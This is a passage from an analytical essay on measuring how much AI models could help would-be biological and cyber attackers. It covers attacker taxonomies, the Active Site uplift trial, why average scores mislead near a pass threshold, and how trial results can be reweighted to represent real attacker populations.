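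Montague's case rests on reasoning about ecosystems and how technologies develop, and his enormous difficulty factor is not a measurement. He also excludes attackers who use an existing agent, because he says they are not using biotechnology to develop a weapon and defenders would know how to respond, though he accepts that such agents are still dangerous. Laws on AI risk cover much smaller disasters than the one he considers. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage. An attack on that scale need not involve a new agent that spreads by itself, so Montague's hardest step may not be necessary.

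He advises policymakers to put less emphasis on controlling access to biological tools, which he thinks restrains people who were never a threat, and more on intelligence work to detect large weapons programmes. This advice makes sense if the only concern is a global catastrophe and he is right about testing. For a smaller attack, the people he dismisses may include the near-threshold actors.

### Sorting attackers into classes

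A single scale of power is simple to use, but like the ladder picture, it does not distinguish a rich amateur from a poor expert. The alternative is to sort attackers into classes.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon. Each has several tiers, based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. He notes that automated tests, attempts by experts to elicit harmful behaviour, and uplift trials make different assumptions about the attacker, often without stating them. He thinks this matters most for open-weight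 models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer can't withdraw one after discovering that its tests assumed the wrong attacker.

A profile like this can distinguish a trained biologist without money from a wealthy group without a biologist, and AI might help one of them much more than the other.

But classes hide differences among their members. Two people can both count as having "some" prior knowledge even if one needs only a hint and the other needs a degree, and the density formula depends on that difference. Finer tiers would help, but they multiply the number of profiles. Six attributes with three tiers each already give 729, and estimating the added risk would require knowing roughly how many motivated people fit each one. Zhang's taxonomy is meant to make the assumptions behind tests explicit, and it doesn't supply those numbers. The six attributes also leave out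 motive, so a complete profile describes what an attacker could do but not how many people with that profile want to attack anyone.

Organisational capacity matters because groups change the distribution of capability. Suppose each person has a one in ten chance of being able to carry out any given stage, independently of the other stages. Someone working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to do all four. In a group of five, where each stage needs only one competent member, the chance is about 2.8%, or 280 times as high. This overstates the advantage, because real groups also quarrel, leak and get infiltrated. Still, if the dangerous actors tend to be groups, the distribution of individual skill is a poor guide to how capable those actors are. Montague thinks they do tend to be groups, and names Aum Shinrikyo as the kind of organisation to worry about, since it could pool the resources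 of many members and was small enough to escape notice.

### Why averages across classes go wrong

Actor classes also matter when analysts multiply stage probabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* separates types of actor in its biological model but not in its cyber model, where each probability applies to everyone who has passed the earlier stages, whatever their class.

Using one overall probability of passing each stage is enough to describe the present if the probabilities are accurate, but it can fail when AI changes one of them. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 attackers are skilled and pass each of four stages 90% of the time, while the other 9,000 pass each stage 10% of the time. About 657 attackers succeed. Overall, 18% pass the first stage, but 50% of those go on to pass the second, because half the remaining attackers are skilled.

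Now suppose AI gets everyone through the first stage. An analyst who raises the first probability from 18% to 100% and leaves the others unchanged would predict 3,650 successes, but the true number is 738. Most of the people AI gets through the first stage are unskilled and fail at a later stage, which lowers the pass rates there. Of the 81 successes AI adds, 73 are by skilled attackers. The analyst would avoid the overestimate by calculating the two classes separately.

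Newcomers attracted by AI increase $N$ in the density formula. They probably also change $f(t)$, since people who join only because AI makes an attack look feasible are likely to be less capable than those who were already trying. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes modelling work on nine cyberattack scenarios, counts actors separately from attempts per actor, which distinguishes newcomers from existing attackers who attack more often.

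### Which attackers developers have in mind

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The leading companies' cyber thresholds mostly don't specify which attackers the company is worried about. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes the wording in force when it appeared in July 2026, and none of that wording names a type of attacker. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Anthropic had no cyber threshold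 because it had dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds depend in different ways on how capability is spread among attackers. Google DeepMind's is about harm, so in principle applying it requires estimating how many attackers there are and how close they are to success. OpenAI's thresholds are about what the model can do, which is easier to test. But a model that meets one of them could add little harm if few attackers are in a position to use the ability, and a model that meets neither could add a lot if many attackers need only modest help.

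According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. There are few such programmes, and they are near the top of the capability distribution. How much a model helps a state programme is weak evidence of how much it helps an amateur, and vice versa, so a company worried about both kinds of attacker needs to test for both.

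*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adjusts for release conditions by multiplying the expected harm from a model by a single number: 1 if the public can use it through the company's servers, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download it. The paper calls this a simplifying assumption. Restrictions probably don't affect all attackers in the same proportion. An attacker who can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model gains more from an open release than one who can't, and attackers who can do this are likely to be more capable in other ways too, at least in cybercrime. An open release could therefore change which attackers get the most help, as well as the total amount of help.

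### Do the people with the motive have the ability?

The formula uses the density among motivated people, which may differ greatly from the density in the general population. If motive is rarer among capable people, few attackers will be near a high threshold, even if many people have the skill.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI could undo this protection. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Transformer quotes, he writes that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He worries that there may be many such people and that, given an easy way to kill millions, one of them would sooner or later use it. He adds that AI may help people who already have expertise do more damage.

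The effect he describes can be large even when AI lowers the threshold only moderately. Suppose ability among a million people follows a power law with an exponent of 1, and 10,000 of them could carry out a particular attack. If one in 10,000 of those people is motivated, there is one capable attacker. Halving the required ability makes another 10,000 people capable. That adds one attacker if motive is equally rare among them, but five if one in 2,000 is motivated. When motive is more common among less skilled people, each reduction in the threshold adds more attackers than the distribution of skill alone would suggest.

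Amodei's argument, however, differs from the claim about near-threshold actors. "Otherwise average" people presumably lack several of the things an attack needs, so his argument relies on AI giving broad and strong help, and the near-threshold claim can fail under those conditions. If the help is narrower, the correlation between motive and ability still matters, but only for people whose shortfall is small enough for AI to make up.

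The main objection is that few people want to carry out such attacks. David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. Biological attacks have stayed rare even as expertise has spread. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history, according to Transformer.

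This is good evidence that motive is rare among experts. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because someone without the skill would not have carried out an attack even if they had wanted to. Amodei already assumes that experts rarely want to attack, so to refute his argument, a critic would have to show that motive is just as rare among non-experts, or that AI can't make up for their lack of expertise.

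*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Amodei about motive. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because technology limited what attackers could do, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. A record of many failed attempts would support this view, but a record of few attempts would not refute it, since people seldom try what they believe to be impossible.

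Someone who wants to kill people may not want to do it with a pathogen. Transformer points out that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or access to resources, and asks whether he would choose a bioweapon over bullets if he had the chance. If most violent people prefer weapons they know, making bioweapons more accessible will add fewer attackers than the number of violent people suggests. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy says he suspects that people share some inhibition against using biology to cause harm, though this is hard to know. He also thinks the inhibition could vanish quickly if someone, especially a state, openly treated biological weapons as acceptable again. More people at every level of ability would then want to use them, even if the technology hadn't changed.

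There have been similar warnings before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, calls it a "myth" that the growth of amateur biology could give bioterrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. It quotes earlier predictions, including a 2008 article that imagined practically anyone of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. The lack of deadly attacks since then is a reason for caution about such predictions. It doesn't show that people lacked a motive, because cheaper kits may have left the hardest step as hard as before. If so, the risk AI adds depends on whether it helps with that step.

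## Why can the average result of an uplift trial mislead?

Uplift trials often report how much AI raised the average score. A one-point gain adds the same amount to that average whether the person started far below the pass mark or just under it, but only someone just under it can go from failing to passing with that point.

### Points and passes

Suppose 100 people take a test with a pass mark of 80. In one trial, AI raises everyone's score from 30 to 50, so the mean gain is 20 points, but nobody passes. In another trial, a different AI system raises 20 people's scores from 75 to 82 and does nothing for the other 80 people. The mean gain is only 1.4 points, but 20 more people pass. Ranking the two systems by mean gain would put the first ahead, even though only the second helped anyone pass.

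Education researchers know this problem from school tests. The US law No Child Left Behind set a goal of 100% proficiency, and states judged schools largely by the percentage of students above a cut score. The statistician Andrew Ho (2008) criticised this practice in *The problem with “proficiency”*, arguing that such percentages depend on where the cut score is and how many students are near it. The same improvement can therefore look large at one cut score and small at another, and a gap between two groups can appear to grow at one and shrink at the other.

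For example, suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and everyone improves by five points. If the passing score is the old average, the pass rate rises by 13 percentage points. If it is two standard deviations above the old average, the pass rate rises by only 2.5 points. As with attackers, the increase depends on how many people start just below the threshold.

Ho favoured averages and other summaries of the whole distribution, because the officials who choose a school's cut score could have chosen another. A biosecurity analyst would draw a different lesson, because an attacker faces a threshold that no official chose. A production attempt either yields a working agent or it doesn't. A trial's pass mark is somewhere in between, since it represents a real requirement but researchers decide where to put it.

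### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the eight-week Active Site trial, the largest published test of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The 153 novices came from around Boston, most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Between June and August 2025 they worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them attempt each task as often as they liked.

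The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block some biological questions. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Three of the five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus) formed the core sequence. The researchers' main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did. The table combines that result with the rates for single tasks, which come from Active Site's summary.

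| Task | Passed with AI and internet | Passed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the core sequence, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about equally compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group passed, compared with 63% of the internet group, and this difference is significant if taken alone.

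Because the numbers were so small, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial ended. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with mild harm, no effect or substantial help. They had planned for a much larger effect, with 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group completing the core sequence. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

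The AI group's lead was more consistent on partial progress, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. (Active Site's summary uses a shorter list and counts 16 of 17.) But completing only some of the steps does not produce a virus, and this lead is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are sequential and mostly the same people complete each one.

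Successes also clustered in the same people. Nobody could attempt virus production before passing cell culture, so anyone who passed both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, only about two people in each group would have passed both, instead of four and five. The 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions probably explain part of this, since many of them would have failed several tasks. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the suspicion that people who are good at one stage tend to be good at others, which average pass rates for separate tasks can't show.

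### A success rate is a net change

Comparing success rates avoids counting points far below the pass mark, but it still does not show how many people passed because of AI.

Every participant is one of four types: they would pass with or without AI, fail with or without it, pass only with it, or pass only without it. Someone might pass only without AI because a chatbot gave them bad advice or wasted their time. The trial observes each person under one condition, so it can't tell who belongs to which type. Let $h$ be the share who pass only with AI and $g$ the share who pass only without it. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are now the success rates of the AI and internet groups, then, ignoring sampling error,

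$$p_1 - p_0 = h - g$$

A difference of zero could mean that AI changed nothing for anyone, or that it helped and harmed equal numbers. The two success rates do set limits on $h$. Everyone who passes only with AI is among those who pass with it, so $h$ can't be larger than $p_1$. They are also among those who fail without it, so $h$ can't be larger than $1 - p_0$ either:

$$\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0) \leq h \leq \min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)$$

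For the core sequence, the share who succeeded only because of AI could therefore be between 0 and 5.2%. At the lower limit, AI helped nobody succeed, and 1.4% of participants failed because of it. At the upper limit, all four people who succeeded with AI would have failed without it, and everyone able to succeed with the internet alone would have failed with AI. That is far-fetched, but the two success rates don't rule it out. For cell culture, where AI seemed to help most, the limits are 14% and 45%.

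If AI never makes anyone worse off, $g$ is zero and the difference between the groups equals the share of people AI helped. People who read a difference in success rates as a count of those helped assume this, often without noticing. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, gives some reason to doubt it here. He says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

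The difference $h - g$ is the right figure for how AI changes the total number of attacks today, because an attack that AI ruins offsets one that it makes possible. But $h$ matters for future attacks, because developers try to fix bad advice. If the losses disappear and the gains remain, the net number of added successes rises even though AI helps no one new. Attackers whom AI hinders can also stop using it, while those it helps will carry on.

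### Rare people in small groups

Suppose one novice in 1,000 is near the threshold for the core sequence, and AI would enable every such novice to complete it. A group of 77 would contain 0.08 such people on average, with a 93% chance of containing none. The trial would almost certainly have recorded no effect, even though AI would enable about 10 extra successes among 10,000 motivated people of the same kind.

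Even a much larger trial could miss the effect. A group would need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one near-threshold person. Detecting the effect in the success rates would take far more, because one extra success per 1,000 people is hard to distinguish from chance variation in the 6% or so who succeed anyway. Each group would need nearly 900,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance.

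Even if researchers could somehow verify that AI had caused none of the 77 to cross the threshold, the true share could still be as high as 3.8%, at 95% confidence.

Hong and colleagues compared participants by nonverbal reasoning, experience of biology and experience with language models, and found no clear differences in how much AI helped. They could check this only for cell culture, because too few people passed the other tasks. Every participant was a novice, so the trial can't show much about people who lack only one skill. Volunteers in Boston may also differ from would-be attackers.

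### Two explanations for one failure rate

In molecular cloning, 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. The other novices may have failed because they lacked the manual skill to follow good advice, or because the advice was bad. A better chatbot would probably make little difference if they lacked the skill, but it might help a lot if the advice was bad.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to find out which was true. With colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and at RAND, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials for the task asked for the right ones. Since only 12 of those people succeeded, a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

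The notebooks showed that many participants had ordered several components, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used components that could not have worked, and four more had the right components but used the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% based on the original figures.

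The 31 people who made the wrong choice could in principle have made the right one on a computer. If they had, and had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people would have passed instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well are likely to have been more careful at the bench too. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of those who chose badly might have failed anyway.

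They report that AI models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift. This prediction about people is based on tests of models, and only a repeat of the laboratory trial can confirm it. Their analysis doesn't change the success rates for cloning, which were 16% with AI and 18% without, but it suggests that at least some participants in the AI group were closer to the threshold than they had seemed.

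### Larger gains at a computer

Trials that ask for written answers have found much bigger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies data for training them. Novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts working without it on three of the four sets with expert scores.

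The study used models from the same period as the Active Site trial, so better models are unlikely to explain the contrast. The tasks differ more than the models do. A computer task tests whether someone can find and reason about information, which is mostly part of planning, while the laboratory tasks also require manual skill and weeks of persistence.

The ratio also leaves out how low the scores were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the averages behind the ratio at about 5% and 17%. The post is harsh about the whole study, but its objection to the ratio is fair, because even after a gain of 12 percentage points the average novice gets about five questions in six wrong. An average of 17% could also mean either that everyone answers one question in six correctly, or that a sixth of the people answer every question correctly and the rest answer none. In the second case, many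 more people would be able to pass a demanding test.

Zhang and colleagues partly separate these cases by reporting the average for the top half of participants alongside the overall average. But the top half is still a broad group, and the study had few participants. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Another 47 did the coding tasks, usually one each. Ten people can answer enough questions to give a fairly precise average, but we learn nothing from them about a person who is one in a thousand.

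Average scores with AI also depend on how well people use it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of practical virology, the Hindustan Times reports, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%. In theory, a novice could therefore have improved a good deal by relying on a strong model's answers instead of their own judgement. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, similarly writes for METR that such trials measure a combination of what the model can do and what participants manage to get out of it. People may become better at using AI, so an average from 2025 could underestimate what the same models can do for a practised user. But using them more is not enough by itself. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI heavily were not clearly more successful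 at cell culture than those who used it little.

Forecasters seem wary of treating a ratio like 4.16 as a measure of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants considered a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial that found a fivefold uplift, and associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The increase might be closer to fivefold if novices caused all such outbreaks and every other stage were easy for them. Participants evidently expected much of the risk to come from sources other than novices, or most of the helped novices to fail at some other stage.

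### Scores and fatal mistakes in developers' trials

AI developers run their own biology trials before they release a model, and often grade written plans. Many early trials were small, and Zhang and colleagues mention samples of 8 to 10 people. They also say that notable gains in Anthropic's novice trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

AI can raise the average score in an uplift trial without helping anyone produce a complete, workable plan. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI improved novices' plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) describes trials with biologists who had doctorates. Participants with AI earned an average of 64% of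 the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

The number of critical errors in a plan, meaning mistakes that would each be enough to make it fail, is a better guide to whether the plan would work than its overall score. A plan can earn 90% of the marks and fail because of one critical error, while a rougher plan without any might work. But averaging the number of critical errors can mislead in the same way as averaging scores. If AI cuts the critical errors in every plan from six to three, the average halves but no plan becomes viable, whereas removing the only critical error from one plan in ten lowers the average by just 0.1 and makes 10% of plans viable. Developers would tell readers more by publishing how many plans had no critical errors, how many had one, and so on. The plans with exactly one correspond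 to near-threshold actors, because correcting that error would make them viable.

An overall average can also combine groups that AI affects differently. In the OpenAI study that supplied Walsh's probabilities, AI raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference may be noise. If it is real, an average over both groups overstates the gain for students and understates it for experts, who had less left to learn.

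### Why researchers still use averages

The main advantage of averages is precision, because a pass rate records only whether each participant passed. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20, AI adds 10 points to everyone, and the pass mark is 40 points above the internet group's average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a trial would need about 63 people in each group if it compared averages and about 340 if it compared pass rates. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti, so most organisations could not realistically recruit five times as many participants.

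Averages also give earlier warning than pass counts do. If AI lifts everyone's scores from 30 to 50 this year and from 50 to 85 next year, a trial that reports only passes will show no gain this year and everyone passing next year. The 20-point gain in the first trial at the start of this section is therefore worth knowing about, even though nobody in it passes.

An average is also harder to manipulate than a pass rate. A developer seeking a reassuring result could set a pass mark so high that nobody in either group reached it, or wait for the data and then choose the mark that showed the smallest difference. Honest researchers sometimes have to change a pass mark too. After the Active Site trial had ended, but before they knew who had used AI, Hong and colleagues lowered the required virus yield to a fifth of the original figure because the first target had proved unrealistic. They disclosed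 the change, and the result was protected because they didn't know who was in which group, but readers can't always count on disclosure or blinding in other trials.

People who know they will be judged by pass rates may change what they do. Ho's *Beyond the Bubble* describes growing evidence that proficiency targets led teachers to focus on students just below the cut score, whom they call "bubble" students, and that these students made disproportionate gains. The teachers had understood that help produces the most passes when it goes to people near the threshold. This fact makes near-threshold attackers important, but it also tempts people who are judged by pass rates to focus on raising them.

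In schools, the choice between average score and pass rate often matters little. The Shanker Institute's *Proficiency Rates And Achievement Gaps* compared changes in US states' average scores and proficiency rates between 2009 and 2011. For students from low-income families, the two moved in the same direction in 43 states. They disagreed in seven, and in six of those one measure changed only slightly while the other stayed flat. The two measures tend to agree when an improvement is spread fairly evenly over a large population with many people near the cut score. The school data therefore give little assurance that the measures will agree if AI helps a few people a lot, or if almost everyone is far from the threshold.

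Averages are also harder to compare across trials than they look. A rubric that gives half its marks for background knowledge will show a larger gain from AI than one that gives most of its marks for solving the hardest problem, even if the participants wrote identical plans. The choice of rubric affects an average much as the choice of cut score affects a pass rate. Two laboratories can at least define success at a physical task in the same way. Righetti argues that the Active Site trial's success rates are useful partly as a baseline that would make a future gain of, say, 15 percentage points easier to interpret.

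### What else a trial should report

Trials should keep reporting averages but also report outcomes that show who is near the threshold. The American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2021) gives schools similar advice. It recommends using several complementary measures because the percentage of proficient students depends heavily on the cut score.

The simplest addition to the average result is the full distribution of scores in each group, with pass rates at several marks fixed in advance. A reader who thinks an attack requires a score of 90 could then check the results at 90, even if the researchers set the pass mark at 80. When there are too few participants to publish individual scores safely, reporting how many scored within five or ten points of the pass mark would still be useful.

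For trials with several tasks, researchers should publish how many people in each group passed each combination of tasks. Active Site followed the same participants through all five tasks, so it could report how many failed exactly one core task, how many failed two, and whether AI changed those numbers. The separate rates in the table above don't show this. People who failed exactly one core task would be near-threshold candidates for the core sequence, though not necessarily for a whole attack.

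Testing participants before the trial would narrow the range for the share AI helped. Suppose 50% of each group passes, so AI could have helped anywhere from 0 to 50% of participants. Now suppose the test divides participants into a strong half, in which 90% pass with or without AI, and a weak half, in which 10% do. At most 10% of each half can have passed only because of AI, so the limit for the whole group falls from 50% to 10%, with no extra participants. A real test would separate people less cleanly, but even a mediocre one would narrow the range. In the Active Site trial, nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture in the internet group.

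A second phase could measure the effect on near-threshold participants directly. At the end of the trial, the researchers would take everyone in the internet group who had failed exactly one task, randomly give AI to half of them, and allow both halves the same number of further attempts. If 8 out of 20 passed with AI and 3 out of 20 without it, AI would have raised the pass rate by 25 percentage points among the people who matter most for the near-threshold claim. The half without AI shows how many would have passed anyway with more attempts. With 20 people in each half, the estimate would still be rough, but researchers would learn much less about this group from a trial of the same total size that averaged over everyone.

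A final score can also miss how long participants took. In the Active Site trial, people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which could matter a great deal to someone with limited money or a reason to hurry. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how to report this, though it studies AI research rather than misuse. In that pilot, participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, with either a newer or an older AI model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. A misuse trial could similarly report how long each participant took to reach the pass mark and how many never reached it.

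Finally, researchers who find no effect should report the smallest share of participants AI could have helped across the threshold for their trial to have had a good chance of detecting it. If a trial could have detected AI helping one in five participants cross the threshold but not one in fifty, its result is reassuring about a general rise in novices' abilities but provides very little evidence about the few people who were already close.

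## How can trial results be reweighted to represent real attackers?

The volunteers in an uplift trial rarely resemble the people who would misuse AI. If the two groups differ in a way that affects how much AI helps, the trial's average can be wrong for attackers even if it is right for the volunteers. Reweighting tries to correct this by making each type of participant count in proportion to its share of the attackers.

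Suppose a trial's participants are 90% novices and 10% people with laboratory training, and that AI raises the trained people's success rate by 10 percentage points but does not help the novices. The average gain is 1 point. If 40% of would-be attackers are trained, the average gain across all attackers is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. If 1,000 such attackers each attempted the task, AI would add 40 successes, all by trained people, whereas applying the trial's average would give 10.

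Medical researchers have the same problem when the patients in a trial differ from those a doctor sees. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) surveys the methods they use. The calculation above, called post-stratification, is one of the simplest.

### The four steps

Researchers start by choosing traits that change how much AI helps and that differ in frequency between trial participants and real attackers. Only traits that meet both conditions matter. Any trait that predicts success without AI would meet the first, at least in percentage points, even if AI multiplied everyone's chance of success by the same factor. If that factor were 1.4, the rough estimate from the Active Site trial, someone with a 5% chance would gain 2 points and someone with a 40% chance would gain 16.

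The next step is to compare people with and without AI inside each group. The researchers then multiply each group's gain, $\Delta_i$, by its share of the attackers, $w_i$, and add up the results:

$$\text{average gain for attackers} = w_1 \Delta_1 + w_2 \Delta_2 + \cdots + w_L \Delta_L$$

Finally, they calculate the margin of error for the reweighted result. Suppose the trial above had 1,000 participants, half of them with AI. Novices succeeded 5% of the time with or without AI, and trained people succeeded 30% of the time without it and 40% with it. The unweighted average gain is 1 percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of 3.2 points. The reweighted gain is 4 points, with a margin of 7.6, because it depends heavily on only 100 trained participants. A trial of the same size with 400 trained people and 600 novices would have had a margin of 4.3.

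These margins are calculated as if the 40% were known. If the trained share could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, the estimate ranges from 1 to 7 points, even before accounting for sampling error.

Very small groups make the result erratic. If only two trained people had taken part, and the one with AI succeeded while the other failed, the reweighted gain would be 40 points. Degtiar and Rose note that researchers can trim extreme weights, but this changes which population the result describes.

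Dividing people by more traits creates more of these small groups. If Zhang's attributes define 729 attacker profiles, a trial with 153 participants leaves at least 576 of them empty. Statisticians can instead fit a model that predicts outcomes from traits. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) explains how to combine such a model with one that predicts who joins the trial. In a large enough sample, the combined estimate is right if either model is right.

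But these methods need data on the traits of individuals in the target population. A hospital can get that data from its records, but nobody has a representative sample of would-be attackers. For misuse, the best anyone can do is probably to divide attackers into a few broad groups and estimate each group's share.

### What has to be true

Random assignment makes the comparison within a trial fair. To extend the result to attackers, researchers must also assume that people with the same recorded traits would gain equally inside and outside the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues call this a strong assumption that researchers cannot test with the data.

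Weighting by training fails easily when the gain depends on being near the threshold, because the trained group includes both people who are near it and people who are not. Suppose 20% of the trained participants were one skill short and gained 50 points, while the rest gained nothing, which gives the 10-point average for trained people. If 60% of trained attackers are one skill short, their average gain is 30 points, and the average for all attackers is 12 points, not 4.

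Degtiar and Rose list four ways a study can differ from the world it is meant to represent: the people, setting, treatment and outcomes. Most reweighting methods adjust only for differences in the people.

The Active Site volunteers worked openly in an equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker has to pay for equipment and hide its purpose, and may stop early for fear of arrest. Secrecy might make AI more useful, because the attacker can ask a chatbot questions that would be too risky to ask a colleague. It might also make AI less useful, if the attacker worries that the AI company will report suspicious questions. A trial without secrecy can't show which effect is larger.

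Persistence can also raise or lower the gain. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on each attempt from 10% to 15%. The gain is 5 points for someone who tries once and about 15 points for someone who tries ten times. For someone who tries thirty times, the gain is only about 3.5 points, because they would almost certainly have succeeded without AI. Knowing that attackers are more determined than volunteers is therefore not enough to tell whether a trial overstates or understates the gain.

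The "treatment" in an uplift trial is access to particular models, used in a particular way. Active Site's participants had models without safety classifiers, while an attacker might face those filters or use a weaker model without them. Skill at using AI also matters. METR reports that 40% of participants in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image to the models, though doing so might have helped them troubleshoot experiments. An attacker who uploaded images might gain more than a volunteer with the same scientific background who did not.

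The weights are also uncertain, because they depend on a model of the attacker population built from scattered evidence. AI may change that population by attracting newcomers, so weights based on past attackers may be wrong for future ones.

### When a group was never sampled

Reweighting also requires every relevant type of attacker to have some chance of being in the trial. Active Site recruited only novices, so its results can't be reweighted to represent experienced people.

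Extrapolating the trend from the least to the most experienced novices would not solve this. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) gives the example of HIV trials that admitted only patients whose count of a type of immune cell was on one side of a cut-off. Even if we knew exactly how the effect changed with the count among those patients, we would learn nothing about the effect on patients on the other side. In biology, the gain from AI might rise with experience as people learn to judge its answers, then fall once they no longer need help.

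*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to handle a group missing from a trial. Analysts can limit their conclusion to the groups in the trial, ignore the trait that distinguishes the missing group, or use outside evidence to model that group. To test these options, the researchers used data from a trial that offered people either home test kits for sexually transmitted infections or a visit to a clinic. They deleted the women from the data and tried to estimate the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women.

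The kits worked better for men, so both limiting the analysis to men and ignoring sex overstated the benefit for the whole clinic. Modelling the women with accurate outside information gave nearly the right answer, but inaccurate information led to another overestimate. Zivich and colleagues could check their estimates against the women's real results, but nobody studying attackers would know whether their outside information was accurate.

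A safer option is to calculate the best and worst possible results for the missing group. Suppose 40% of attackers are trained, but the trial included only novices, who gained nothing from AI. Without other data on trained people, AI could change their success rate by anything from −100 to +100 points, so the average change across all attackers is between −40 and +40 points. If another study finds that 30% of trained people succeed without AI, the range narrows to between −12 and +28. If we also assume that AI never lowers anyone's chance of success, the lower limit rises to zero.

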